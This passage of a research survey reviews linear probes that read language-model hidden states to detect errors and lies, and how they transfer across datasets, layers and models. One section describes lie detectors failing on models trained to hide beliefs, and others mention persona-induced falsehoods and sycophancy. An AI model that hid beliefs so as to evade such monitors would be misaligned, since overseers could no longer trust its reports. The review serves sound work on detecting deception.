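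Linear probes separated corrupted problems from clean ones with AUROCs above 0.98. But among the corrupted problems, the same probes had AUROCs of only 0.47 to 0.53 for predicting which ones would turn a right final answer into a wrong one. The models' stated confidence collapsed to two values at the ends of the scale, and answers at both ends were wrong about equally often. Goel and colleagues interpret the rating as a yes-or-no check on whether the output looks plausible. The similar error rates show that the rating is a poor guide to correctness, but they don't show that it tracks plausibility.

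It is also unclear whether the models had noticed the errors. When the team averaged the hidden states over all the prompt's tokens, the probe for Qwen2.5 3B reached about 0.91 at layer 0, before any layer had computed anything. That average reflects only which tokens the prompt contains, so the wrong numbers must have been largely recognisable from the text alone.

At the last token alone, the probe's AUROC was 0.5 at layer 0 and rose by about 0.4 after one layer. Goel and colleagues take this as evidence that the signal comes from computation. But if every prompt ends in the same token, the layer-0 score would almost have to be 0.5. One layer can copy information about earlier numbers to the last token, but it seems unlikely to be checking the arithmetic.

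The best evidence for a more general error signal is that the probes detected kinds of error absent from their training data, including off-by-one answers, with AUROCs above 0.91. But even off-by-one answers might be easy to recognise if correct answers to the generated problems tend to be round numbers.

The models may still use the signal, even though it didn't predict wrong answers. They solved only 23 to 31% of the clean problems, so there were few right answers that corruption could turn wrong. A probe that gives almost every corrupted problem a high score also has little variation in its scores to rank them by.

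Goel and colleagues had the model redo the corrupted step whenever the probe flagged a problem. The share of problems the probe flagged fell from 96–100% to 32–39%, but accuracy hardly improved. With Qwen2.5 3B, 21 of 65 answers changed from wrong to right and 16 from right to wrong. They conclude that the probed signal isn't necessarily the immediate cause of the wrong answers, and they claim only "decodability, not causation". Their caution is justified, because the intervention changed the text as well as the hidden states, and a model that fails most clean problems will also often fail after a correction.

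### A scholar from 1500

*Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, a forum study by Ghosh (2026), removes the truth directions. Ghosh told Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo models to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. The models affirmed 41 to 89% of the falsehoods that people believed at the time, up from 3 to 6% at baseline. The readings of linear truth probes also shifted towards "true".

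Removing the truth directions reduced the effect by only 0 to 13%. For example, if a persona raised the share of affirmed falsehoods from 5% to 65%, a 13% reduction in that increase would leave the share at about 57%. Removal should have undone most of the effect if the models affirmed these falsehoods because their hidden states had moved along those directions. Ghosh also trained a probe at the position of the generated answer. Its score correlated with the answer at 0.82 to 0.94 but accounted for only 1 to 18% of the effect.

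This is one author's preliminary result, posted in November 2026. Ghosh is fairly confident about the effect but less certain about the mechanism, and tested only linear probes. The persona may also change many directions that carry the same information, in which case removing a few would leave the rest, as with the line break in Gemma. Still, a correlation of 0.9 with so small an effect is a good reason not to infer that a model uses a direction just because the direction is predictive.

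The shift in the probes is also hard to interpret, because the model might represent the falsehoods as true or only as things the scholar would say. *When role playing do models believe what they say* describes a useful control, which compares falsehoods that the historical figure believed with falsehoods on the same topics that the figure would have rejected. Both kinds are false today, so a probe that tracks present-day truth should score them alike.

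What a truth probe detects also depends on its training. Anthropic found that prompting alone can make standard truth probes classify false statements as true. The company then trained probes on examples that included some claims implanted in the model, labelled by whether they were actually true. When falsehoods had been implanted by training a model on synthetic documents, these probes still classified only the most plausible ones as true.

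### Questions that have no answer

Abstention is another test of whether a model acts on what a probe detects, because a model that recognises an unanswerable question should be able to decline it. The 2026 LessWrong post *Abstention geometry knowledge and behaviour are dissociable* tested Llama 3.1 8B on 3,369 questions, of which 1,031 had no definite answer. A linear probe at the end of the question told the two kinds apart with 97.4% balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on each kind. But Llama abstained on only 24.4% of the unanswerable questions.

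The post's counts also imply that Llama abstained on 27% of the answerable questions. Its abstentions therefore seem almost unrelated to whether a question had an answer.

The author suggests three explanations. Training on human feedback may have taught the model to give any answer rather than none. Its training text may contain few examples of people saying "I don't know". Or the probe may be detecting a related feature, such as plausibility. The last explanation deserves serious attention because the answerable questions came from existing sets like TriviaQA, while the others were written to be unanswerable and included subjective and hypothetical questions. A probe could probably separate many of them by style.

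The behavioural labels also have problems. The post counts any answer to an unanswerable question as a hallucination, but a model can discuss a hypothetical without making anything up. A model with 3 billion parameters labelled which responses were abstentions, and the author checked 15 of its labels. The study included no intervention, so it shows that the probe's score and the model's behaviour diverge, but not whether one influences the other.

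*Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* reports an intervention on a similar problem, in which models receive mathematics and coding prompts that are impossible to satisfy. Before they started to answer, the models represented the impossibility along a direction nearly perpendicular to the one that governs refusals of harmful requests. Steering along this direction still made the models more or less likely to respond to the flaw in the prompt, depending on the sign, and stronger steering had a larger effect. Steering along random directions did not have this effect.

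This is a counterexample to arguments from geometry, including Miao and Ungar's. A direction can affect behaviour even if it is nearly perpendicular to another direction linked to related behaviour, because later layers can compute one signal from another. The base models already had the same near-perpendicular arrangement before instruction tuning. If Llama's failure to abstain has a similar origin, human feedback probably doesn't fully explain it.

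Ablation has been less successful. In *Two Refusals or One?*, a linear probe identified abstention due to missing knowledge with 100% accuracy on held-out examples, but removing the corresponding direction had little effect. Models may store this information in several places, which would explain why adding to one copy changes behaviour but removing one copy doesn't. This is only a guess, because the two studies used different prompts.

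### Unspoken knowledge or a supplied judgement

A probe may predict errors better than the model's own statements do for two main reasons. The model may have judged the answer unreliable without saying so, or it may never have made that judgement and the probe learned to make it in training.

Suppose a model represents that a question is about a film actor and that the actor's name is rare, because both facts help it look for an answer. Training a probe on thousands of graded answers gives both features negative weights, because the model usually gets such questions wrong. The link between these features and errors comes from the grades, so the model itself need not compute the weighted sum that the probe uses to predict an error.

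Miao and Ungar's accuracy probe fits this second explanation well, because it learned from the model's graded record. Experiments by Yax and colleagues, which trained models to predict their own accuracy, also give the explanation some support. Consistency tracking appeared early in training and carried over to new subjects, while accuracy tracking appeared later and was more local. If the models had already contained a general judgement of their accuracy, training would probably have brought it out sooner and more widely. This evidence is indirect, though, because the team retrained the models.

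In a talk about their work, Liu and colleagues describe models and probes as different ways of making predictions. The disagreements between the two were roughly symmetrical, with no distinct group of examples where a model seemed to be deceiving anyone, and the two methods were complementary when combined. These results would be surprising if the model's output were just a distorted version of a better judgement that the probe had uncovered.

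The evidence for unspoken knowledge is strongest for the impossible prompts, where pushing along the recognised direction changed what the models did. Gemma's judgement of its own answers involves little unspoken knowledge, because the probe's score closely followed the verdict the model gives when asked.

Showing that a model knows something it doesn't say requires evidence of that knowledge from a source other than the probe. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) built 13 models with hidden beliefs and verified those beliefs in the models' written reasoning and on other tasks. Probes that had detected lies in ordinary models told to lie did much worse on these models. A judge that read the reasoning still had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because the verification favoured beliefs that show up in reasoning. Lying differs from confabulation, and probes trained on factual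 errors might do better or worse. But the drop shows that a probe may miss a belief even when there is good independent evidence that the model holds it.

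## How probes fare on new datasets and tasks

People mostly need probes for answers that nobody has graded, which will differ in some way from the graded answers in the training set. To see how much this matters, researchers train a probe on one dataset and test it on another. Some probes do no better than chance on the new dataset, while others perform almost as well as they did on the original.

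### A shortcut in a standard benchmark

*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines detectors on RAGTruth, a set of 17,790 answers from six language models in which human annotators marked the hallucinations. Every prompt supplies source material that the answer is supposed to stick to. The three tasks are answering a question from short passages, summarising a news story, and writing an overview of a business from JSON data. In one overview, the model said a restaurant had free WiFi although the data listed WiFi as "no".

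The leading detector was ReDeEP, which estimates how much a model draws on the supplied text and how much on what it learned in training. For LLaMA-2 7B it had an AUROC of 0.732. But the reported test results imply that this model hallucinated in 82% of the business overviews, 35% of the question answers and 34% of the summaries. Dubanowska and colleagues therefore tried a rule that ignores the answer and flags every overview. If the three tasks are equally common, the rule flags 54% of hallucinated answers and correctly leaves 88% of the others alone. For a yes-or-no rule, AUROC is the average of those two shares:

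(0.54 + 0.88) / 2 = 0.71

The team measured a score of 0.712, nearly as good as ReDeEP's. A linear probe on the hidden states also separated JSON tasks from other prompts with an AUROC of 1.0, so any detector that uses hidden states could easily learn the same distinction.

The team controlled for the shortcut by scoring each task separately, which reduces the rule's AUROC to 0.5. They compared ReDeEP with four classifiers trained on hidden states. The random forest combines many decision trees, and the sparse autoencoder classifier first translates the hidden state into a large set of features. These are the AUROCs for LLaMA-2 7B:

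| Detector | All tasks | Questions | Overviews | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReDeEP | 0.732 | 0.636 | 0.395 | 0.577 |
| Linear probe | 0.795 | 0.690 | 0.656 | 0.638 |
| Random forest | 0.699 | 0.682 | 0.523 | 0.641 |
| Sparse autoencoder classifier | 0.711 | 0.711 | 0.639 | 0.618 |
| Azaria and Mitchell's classifier | 0.749 | 0.570 | 0.548 | 0.596 |

Every detector but one scored higher on the pooled data than on any single task, and the other matched its best single-task score. The linear probe was the best or close to the best on each task, so the more complex methods gained little. However, the probe's scores come from its best layer, and they are inflated if the team chose that layer using the same test answers. The pattern also varied between models. With LLaMA-3 8B, the linear probe reached 0.875 on questions but only 0.50 on overviews.

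The team then tested transfer between RAGTruth and SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. Again, these are AUROCs for LLaMA-2 7B:

| Detector | SQuAD to SQuAD | RAGTruth to SQuAD | SQuAD to RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.686 | 0.514 | 0.448 |
| Random forest | 0.658 | 0.503 | 0.484 |
| Sparse autoencoder classifier | 0.668 | 0.485 | 0.500 |

Azaria and Mitchell's classifier did slightly better when it moved from RAGTruth to SQuAD, at 0.552.

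The linear probe's transfer results may look worse than they should. In nearly all of these tests, its AUROC equals its reported recall to within rounding. That would happen if the team calculated AUROC from the probe's yes-or-no predictions, as in the formula above, and averaged recall over the two classes. A probe whose scores had all shifted above the threshold would then get an AUROC of 0.5 even if it still ranked the answers perfectly. Azaria and Mitchell's classifier doesn't show this pattern and still scored close to chance, so the ranking probably did suffer. But some of the linear probe's failure could come from a misplaced threshold.

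### Probes that carried over

Obeso and colleagues found much better transfer. They trained their entity probes on about 25,000 answers from five models, covering general topics, biographies, citations, court cases and trivia. They tested the probes on medical questions from HealthBench and mathematics problems from MATH, neither of which was in the training data.

| Test set and model | Linear probe | Semantic entropy |
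|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.856 | 0.654 |
| HealthBench, Llama 3.3 70B | 0.873 | 0.604 |
| MATH, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.845 | 0.852 |
| MATH, Llama 3.3 70B | 0.864 | 0.793 |

The probes score as high on HealthBench as on the long factual answers they were built for. HealthBench covers a new topic, but the task is still to find invented details in long text. The probes' success on MATH is more surprising, because a wrong solution needn't contain an invented name or date. Obeso and colleagues suggest that the probes may have learned a broader signal of correctness.

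Solution length may be a simpler explanation for some of the probe's AUROC. The team scored each solution by its highest-scoring token, so a longer solution has more chances to contain a high score, and harder problems may lead to longer solutions. Comparing the probe with a classifier that uses only length would show how much of the AUROC length explains.

Biographies were also a new subject for the probes that Han and colleagues tested. The 8B model's probe had an AUROC of 0.736 on biographies, lower than its 0.80 in cross-validation but still well above chance.

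### What could explain the difference

One likely reason is that the errors differ in kind. An invented name may be unfamiliar to the model, and a probe can detect that in many kinds of text. The phrase "free WiFi" is familiar, and it's wrong only because it contradicts the listing. Obeso and colleagues say that their method doesn't target contradictions of a supplied document. But this difference can't explain the failure between RAGTruth and SQuAD, because both supply documents. Those probes had an AUROC below 0.7 even on their own datasets, so a fairly small drop would bring them to chance.

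Varied training data probably helps too. Obeso and colleagues trained some linear probes only on long answers and others only on trivia. The long-answer probes came within 0.05 of the trivia probes on trivia, but the trivia probes were about 0.10 behind on long answers. That gap persisted as the training sets grew, so its cause is more likely the variety of claims in long answers than the greater number of labelled entities in each one.

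The size of the shift also differed. Han and colleagues describe the move to biographies as a significant domain shift, but label it "in-domain" in their results table. Both descriptions are reasonable, because the subject changed but GPT-4o-mini had rewritten all the claims in the same standard form. The team thinks this consistency helped the probes. The type of task, the length of the answers and the labelling method all changed between RAGTruth and SQuAD.

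Bhandari and colleagues tested whether shortcuts in the answers cause transfer to fail. They trained an ordinary non-linear probe on TriviaQA answers from Gemma 2 2B. Its AUROC was 0.77 on TriviaQA, 0.65 on HaluEval and 0.54 on PopQA. A second probe, trained on answers with the balanced "True" and "False" endings described earlier, scored 0.76, 0.74 and 0.65 on the same three datasets. Across three models and the two new datasets, the balanced probe did better in five of six comparisons. This is good evidence that answer shortcuts hurt transfer, but the two probes also read different tokens, so the balanced endings may not account for the whole improvement.

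Linear probes trained on the balanced labels transferred less well. The strongest type scored 0.63 to 0.70 on HaluEval and 0.56 to 0.66 on PopQA. Transfer scores can also be misleading. A difference-of-averages probe for Qwen2.5 3B had an AUROC of only 0.54 on TriviaQA validation data, so it can hardly have learned much about correctness from that dataset, yet it reached 0.67 on PopQA. The models often responded to PopQA's ambiguous questions by asking for clarification, which the grader counted as wrong, and the probe may have detected those replies.

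### One direction or many

Cohen, Fahn and de Melo (2025), in *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty*, trained linear probes on 16 datasets covering facts, common sense, science, mathematics and code. The probes' directions were mostly close to perpendicular, whereas they should have been roughly the same if the model had a single internal signal of its own uncertainty. Most probes were also near chance on other datasets. The main exceptions were the fact-lookup sets and three sets of mathematical word problems, GSM8K, ASDiv and SVAMP. Within these groups, a probe trained on one dataset sometimes predicted errors on another as well as that dataset's own probe did.

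Cohen and colleagues measured accuracy at a fixed cut-off, so a misplaced cut-off could again make transfer look worse than it was. But Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, found a similar pattern using AUROC, which doesn't depend on a cut-off. Their probes for Qwen2.5 7B transferred between sets of general factual questions, but not between those sets and biology or mathematics. Pairs of probes with more similar directions also tended to transfer better (correlation 0.59). *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports transfer between similar datasets but inconsistent results across factual recall, logic and mathematics.

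Calling the directions "orthogonal" overstates how separate they are. Azizian and colleagues found that most cosines were below 0.5, but the cosine for one pair of factual datasets was above 0.7. Qwen's hidden states have 3,584 entries, and two random directions in a space that large typically have a cosine of about 1/√3,584, or 0.017, so a cosine of 0.3 would be a substantial overlap. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) compared directions from three datasets in five models and found no cosine above 0.31, with most between −0.17 and 0.17. Some of these directions probably share something, though it could be a common cue such as answer length.

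### The "universal truthfulness hyperplane"

A year before these results, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) reported evidence in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* that enough variety in the training data might solve the problem. They first trained a probe only on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Its accuracy was 82% on TruthfulQA but averaged 54% on eight other datasets. They then trained probes on 41 datasets and tested them on the same eight, whose task types were absent from the training data. Accuracy rose to about 70%, compared with 65% when the model judged the answers itself. Training on 10 examples per dataset worked about as well as training on 800.

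Liu and colleagues took the improvement as evidence that a single hyperplane, the boundary where a linear probe's score is zero, might separate true from false in any task. But their probes combined outputs from several attention heads. GPT models had also written many of the false answers in both the training and test data, so a probe could have learned signs of deliberately written falsehoods. Those signs would transfer to new tasks but wouldn't help the probe predict the model's own mistakes.

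Azizian and colleagues used the models' own answers and got a less encouraging result. They trained probes on six of their seven datasets and tested them on the one left out, and performance dropped substantially whichever dataset that was. A single probe trained on all seven did only slightly worse than probes trained on each dataset separately.

More recent papers also found that joint training works, at least on the tasks it includes. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested instruction-tuned models with at least a billion parameters. Probes trained on one dataset and tested on another had AUROCs of 0.39 to 0.66, compared with 0.73 to 0.91 after joint training on several datasets. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that probes for Llama 3.3 70B transferred well among five types of truth, but that probes trained on sycophancy (telling users what they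 want to hear) or on another kind of lying did not transfer to those five types. The probe for the other kind of lying had an AUROC of about 0.28, so it usually ranked false statements above true ones. A probe trained on all of these types together did well on each of them.

A jointly trained probe can do this by combining unrelated signals, without a universal truth signal. Suppose hidden states have three entries. On history questions, the first entry is 1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones, and the others are 0. The second entry does the same for arithmetic and the third for coding. A probe trained on history has weights (1, 0, 0) and gives every arithmetic answer the same score. A probe trained on history and arithmetic has weights (1, 1, 0) and ranks both perfectly, but it gives every coding answer the same score. Consistent with this, Azizian and colleagues found that adding the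 weights of the seven separate probes worked about as well as training one probe on all seven datasets.

### From prompted lies to verified ones

Research on lie detection also shows that a detector can succeed on examples that are easy to produce and fail on the cases researchers care about. We can't infer from these results how well a confabulation probe works. A lie is a false statement that the speaker believes to be false, and a model that confabulates need not hold any such belief.

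Cooney and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute told 31 models, with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, to lie about trivia they knew. All four of the team's lie detectors tended to work better on more capable models. The team also tested the detectors on the 13 models described earlier, which it had trained to hide a belief or behaviour. Two of the detectors were probes, which the team retrained for each model. One, based on work by Apollo Research, reads the statement itself. Its median balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 on prompted lies by the corresponding original models to 0.52 on the models trained to hide something. The other reads the model's reply when it is asked whether it just lied, and its median fell from 0.81 to 0.65.

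To find out why, the team prompted ordinary models to imitate one of the trained behaviours, hiding a belief about the user's gender. The Apollo probe was still near chance, so it probably couldn't detect this kind of lie. The other probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85, which suggests that training the model to lie caused that probe's drop in accuracy.

The Apollo probe's AUROC, which measures how well it ranks lies above honest answers, fell from 0.91 to 0.75. That is still well above chance, but the probe's balanced accuracy was almost exactly at chance. The team had set the cut-off to flag 1% of ordinary responses, and that cut-off no longer separated lies from honest answers.

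### Why calibration can fail when ranking survives

A change in the base rate (the share of answers that are right) alone can make a probe's probabilities wrong, even if the hidden states of right and wrong answers look exactly as they did in training.

Suppose a probe gives a score of 0.8 to 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, and 0.2 to all other answers. Its training data contain 500 right and 500 wrong answers. The new questions are harder, so the model gets only 200 of 1,000 right.

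| | Right, scored 0.8 | Wrong, scored 0.8 | Share right at 0.8 | Share right at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, 50% right | 400 | 100 | 80% | 20% |
| New data, 20% right | 160 | 160 | 50% | 6% |

On the training data, the probe is perfectly calibrated. On the new data, an answer scored 0.8 is right only half the time, and the expected calibration error rises from 0 to 0.19. The AUROC is 0.80 on both datasets, because it compares the scores of right and wrong answers and doesn't depend on how many there are of each.

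This kind of error is easy to correct. The odds that an answer is right are the probability that it's right divided by the probability that it's wrong. A change in the base rate multiplies the odds for every answer by the same factor:

new odds = old odds × (new base-rate odds / old base-rate odds)

Here the base-rate odds fell from 1 to 0.25, so a score of 0.8 (odds of 4) should become 0.5 (odds of 1). In the probe formula, this adds ln(0.25), about −1.39, to b. The weights w and the ranking stay the same.

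Changes this large in the base rate are realistic. In the RAGTruth data, LLaMA-2 7B hallucinated in 86% of business overviews but 46% of summaries, and GPT-4 hallucinated in 28% of overviews. Anyone moving a probe between such tasks needs at least a small graded sample to estimate the new base rate. They should also use the sample to check the ranking, because new data often change the hidden states too, and then adjusting b won't be enough. The Apollo probe's balanced accuracy, for example, doesn't depend on the base rate, so its drop must have come from a change in the scores themselves.

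## Whether probes carry over between layers and between models

Training fits a probe's weights to one layer of one model. Grading answers is expensive, so it would be convenient to reuse that work elsewhere. Researchers use the word "transfer" for at least four ways of doing this:

| What is reused | Where | New probe trained? |
|---|---|---|
| A probe's weights | Another layer of the same model | No |
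| A probe's weights | Another model's hidden states | No |
| Labelled text from one model | Another model's hidden states | Yes |
| A probe and the model it reads | Text that another model wrote | No |

Reusing a probe's labelled data on another model and reusing its weights can succeed or fail independently. For example, Llama's labelled answers might be excellent for training a new probe on Mistral even if the weights of Llama's own probe would be useless there.

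### Moving a probe between layers

All the layers of a model add to the same residual stream, so a probe has some chance of working at a layer it wasn't trained on. Leaving out the constant b, its score one layer later is

w·h_(ℓ+1) = w·h_ℓ + w·u_(ℓ+1)

where u_(ℓ+1) is the update that the next layer adds. The old score survives unless the update cancels it or swamps it.

Suppose the hidden state is (1, 0) for right answers and (−1, 0) for wrong ones. A probe with weights (1, 0) separates them. If the next layer adds (0, 1) to the right answers and (0, −1) to the wrong ones, the probe still works. If it adds (−1, 1) and (1, −1) instead, the states become (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the probe gives every answer a score of 0. A new probe trained at that layer would learn the weights (0, 1) and separate the answers.

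A study that trains a new probe at every layer therefore shows which layers make the information available, but not whether the same direction carries it in all of them. The layer-by-layer results below all come from studies of this kind.

In the forecasting study, Sarfati and colleagues found that probes on GLM-4.5-Air performed best, and about equally well, from about layer 18 to layer 23. In Eternis-Forecaster 8B, which has 36 layers, probes ranked answers best at about layers 18 to 24.

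Tamoyan and colleagues found a much earlier plateau in Gemma 2 2B, where accuracy levelled off at about 82% around the fifth layer and dipped slightly in the last three. In Pythia 12B, accuracy rose more slowly, through most of the network. The tasks may explain some of the difference from Sarfati's results, since Tamoyan's probes were run on a short prompt about a single fact, while Sarfati's were run on news articles and a long stretch of reasoning.

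The best layer can also depend on the data. In Pythia 1.4B, accuracy was highest in the middle layers on the training facts and in the upper layers on the test facts. Small differences between layers are hard to interpret because each layer's probe had a different starting point and learning rate, chosen to encourage different solutions. For the same reason, comparing the probes' weights wouldn't show whether the signal's direction changes between the model's layers.

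Ashuach and colleagues measured how much better probes predict a model's correctness from its own hidden states than from another model's, on questions where only one of the two models was right. On factual questions, this advantage was around zero in the early layers, became reliably positive at about layers 10 to 15 (roughly a quarter to two fifths of the way through the network), and kept growing after that. On the MATH problems it stayed near zero at every depth, and on GSM1K it was mostly negative.

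If the same pattern holds in Gemma 2 2B, a probe that already works at the fifth layer may mostly detect how obscure the question is, and information about this particular model's memory may appear in later layers. This is a guess, because the two studies used different models and defined their labels differently.

### How choosing the best layer inflates a score

Reporting only the best-scoring layer can make useless probes look informative. Suppose a researcher trains probes at 36 layers and all of them are no better than chance. On a test set of 100 right and 100 wrong answers, the AUROC of such a probe varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.04. If the 36 scores were independent, the highest would average about 0.59.

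The actual inflation is usually smaller, because neighbouring layers have similar hidden states and their probe scores rise and fall together. It grows when the researcher also chooses the token position or the type of probe on the test set.

The remedy is to choose the layer using separate answers, as Sarfati and colleagues did for the two GLM models. They seem not to have done this for Eternis-Forecaster. They compared all 756 combinations of 36 layers, three types of probe and seven points in the reasoning on the 3,020 test answers. The covariance probe did best at layer 21, and they used that probe for their main result on the same answers. Its calibration error of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for stated confidence, may therefore be somewhat too low.

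The probe was still better calibrated than stated confidence on questions that weren't used to compare the layers. On sports questions, the calibration error was 0.064 for the probe and 0.089 for stated confidence, and on questions from Al Jazeera it was 0.140 and 0.178. The margins are smaller than on the main test set, perhaps because that set was used to compare the layers, but the change of topic could also explain the difference.

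Selection can also distort a comparison if one side has more options. When Ashuach and colleagues used the best layer instead of an average over layers, the external probes' lead on GSM1K was between 0.09 and 0.145 for the three smaller models. The external score was the best across several source models and layers, so it had more chances to be high by luck, and the test sets were small. The same bias would favor external probes on factual questions, which makes the lead that models' own states had there more credible.

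The choice of layer matters less when probes perform about equally well across many layers. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, fixed the layer in advance at about 44% of the depth of three models. When they then tried ten depths, the best layer's AUROC, averaged over three kinds of label, was at most 0.004 higher than the fixed layer's.

### Why raw weights fail in another model

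Different models don't share a residual stream. Training doesn't determine which entry of the hidden state will hold which information, so two models can store the same information in different directions. Many pairs of models also have hidden states of different lengths.

In a simple example, model B's hidden states are model A's rotated by 90 degrees, so a state (x, y) in A becomes (−y, x) in B. The value of x is 1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones, while y depends only on the topic. In A, a probe with the weights (1, 0) outputs x and separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly. In B, the same probe outputs −y, so its score depends only on the topic. Rotating the weights as well gives (0, 1), which outputs x again, so every answer gets the same score as in A.

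Further training can shift a single model's internal states in a similar way, so a frozen probe may stop working on the model it was trained on.

### Mapping one model's states onto another's

Nobody knows the rotation between two real models, and the relation may not be a pure rotation. But researchers can estimate it by giving both models the same ordinary sentences and fitting a linear map from B's states to A's:

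h_A ≈ M h_B + c

The sentences need no labels. Applying A's probe to a mapped state gives

w·(M h_B + c) = (Mᵀw)·h_B + w·c

where Mᵀ is the matrix M with its rows and columns swapped. So Mᵀw is a set of weights that reads B's hidden states directly, and w·c is a constant that doesn't affect the ranking.

To move a probe from A to B, we need the map from B to A. Suppose a hidden state (x, y) in A becomes (2x, y) in B. A probe in A with weights (1, 1) computes x + y. The formula changes the weights to (½, 1), which give the same score in B, since ½·2x + y = x + y. If we instead doubled the first weight, as we did with the hidden state, the probe would compute 4x + y. When the map is a pure rotation, both methods give the same weights.

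There is good evidence that linear maps capture much of what models have in common. *Five Architectures, One Shared Space* (2026) fitted maps between every ordered pair of five models, using 128 inputs for each. Among 32 new inputs, a mapped state landed closest to its matching state 70 to 97% of the time, compared with 3% by chance. The best map connected the transformer SmolLM2 with Mamba, which has a different architecture. But general content is probably enough to distinguish 32 inputs, so this doesn't show that a signal about errors would survive the mapping.

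In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) transferred a probe from a model with 70 million parameters to one with 160 million. The transferred probe's accuracy was similar to that of a probe trained on the larger model.

Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, ran a much larger test across different model families. They fitted a map between each pair of models on 600 unlabelled sentences, and allowed it only to rotate the states. The probes were differences between averages at a fixed 60% of each model's depth. These are the AUROCs for the 12 ordered pairs of their first four models:

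| What the probe predicts | Target's own probe | Carried probe | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a request is unsafe (XSTest) | 0.98 | 0.97 | 99% |
| Difficulty of a mathematics problem (MATH-500) | 0.79 | 0.78 | 95% |
| Whether an answer is true (TruthfulQA) | 0.87 | 0.82 | 86% |
| Whether the target model gives in to the user | 0.78 | 0.71 | 75% |

The last column gives the share of the AUROC above 0.5 that the carried probe keeps. On TruthfulQA, a logistic regression trained on the target model did better than the difference between averages, and the carried probe kept only 74% of the logistic regression's advantage over chance.

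Across all 30 pairs of six models, the more flexible maps predicted hidden states more closely than the rotation did, but the probes they carried over performed worse, with a typical AUROC of 0.81 to 0.85, compared with 0.88 for the rotation. Alpman and Altun's explanation is convincing. Ordinary sentences vary a lot along some directions and very little along others, so a flexible map can shrink the low-variation directions and still predict hidden states well, while a rotation can't shrink any direction. The label may depend on those low-variation directions. In a larger set of sentences, a quarter of the directions held 97% of the variation, but about 40% of the MATH-500 probe's squared weight lay outside them.

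Carrying a probe over to another model also saves little labelling. A new probe trained on the target model matched the carried one with about 21 labelled examples on TruthfulQA and 57 on MATH-500. Alpman and Altun recommend retraining whenever the original labelled text is available.

Sadeghi and Becker transferred probes between versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma with 8 to 12 billion parameters, using a flexible map fitted on 12,800 pieces of text. For truthfulness and sentiment, the transferred probes kept 81 to 91% of the target probe's margin above an AUROC of 0.5. Steering directions transferred less reliably, keeping 44 to 93% of their effect.

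The share kept can look generous when the target's own probe is nearly perfect. If the AUROC falls from 0.97 to 0.90, the probe keeps 0.40/0.47, or 85%. Sadeghi and Becker also converted AUROC into the distance between the average scores of the two classes, measured in standard deviations:

d′ = √2 · z(AUROC)

On this scale, the same fall is from 2.66 to 1.81, so the probe keeps 68%. Their carried probes kept 65 to 79%.

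### When the label depends on the model

Most of these labels are the same for every model. An answer in TruthfulQA is true or false regardless of the model, so a signal learned from one model can be useful in another. Labels for self-knowledge vary between models, because models differ in which questions they can answer correctly.

The last row of Alpman and Altun's table comes closest to this problem. Its label records whether the target model changes its answer to match the user's opinion. A logistic regression lost even more than the difference between averages, falling from 0.82 to 0.62. On a shared subset of the prompts, nearly all of the drop for the difference between averages came from models reacting differently to the same prompt. The models' agreement had a Cohen's kappa of 0.26, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement. But on the full set of 300 prompts, 69% of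 the drop came from the direction carrying over badly. These shares are rough because the data covered only 32 claims.

Sadeghi and Becker tested a label much closer to self-knowledge. They asked each model 4,000 PopQA questions, six times each, and marked a question "unknown" if none of the six answers was right. Probes carried over from another model kept 89 to 96% of the target probe's margin above an AUROC of 0.5, even though the models agreed only moderately on which questions were unknown (kappa 0.56 to 0.65).

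The probes may carry over because the models represent their own ignorance in corresponding directions, or because the probes detect obscure subjects. The models had been told they could say "I don't know", and questions where they did so made up 68 to 92% of the "unknown" group. All three models probably decline to answer about obscure people and works, so a probe that detected obscurity would carry over well without reading anything specific to the target. A more informative test would use only questions that one model can answer and the other can't. On those questions, a carried-over probe should pick out the ones the target can answer if it reads the target's own knowledge, and do much worse if it reads obscurity.

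### Training on another model's answers

Researchers can avoid matching hidden states between two models by reusing labelled text. They run the old model's labelled answers through the new model and train a new probe on the hidden states this produces.

Obeso and colleagues tested whether a probe for one model can be trained on another model's answers. They used answers in which invented entities had been labeled by checking the web, which is expensive. A probe for Mistral Small 24B did about equally well whether it was trained on Mistral's own answers or on those of Llama 3.1 8B, with AUROCs within 0.02 of each other. Each of the team's main probes was also trained mostly on other models' answers. Of the roughly 25,000 answers in their training data, Llama 3.1 8B wrote 10,000 and Llama 3.3 70B wrote 9,000.

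This works because the label describes the text, so an invented citation is invented whichever model reads it. The label "Llama answered this question correctly" doesn't carry over, because another model may get the same question wrong. A probe trained on Qwen's hidden states with labels for Llama's answers would learn to predict Llama's errors, and would predict Qwen's only to the extent that the two models fail on the same questions.

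### Reading what another model wrote

Researchers can also use a probe to judge text from a model whose hidden states only its developer can see. They feed the text to an open model and apply the probe to the open model's hidden states.

Obeso and colleagues tested their LoRA probes on every combination of five readers (the models being probed) and five writers (the models that produced the text). The AUROC on another model's text was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of the AUROC on the reader's own. Larger readers did better on every writer's text, although their probes also had more trainable weights. All the readers did better on text from smaller writers. The team suggests that larger models state true facts that a smaller reader doesn't know and so can't confirm.

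Han and colleagues used linear probes to check separate claims from biographies. The readers were Llama models, and the writers included GPT-4o-mini, a closed model from OpenAI. These are the AUROCs:

| Reader | Its own claims | Claims by Llama 3.1 405B | Claims by GPT-4o-mini |
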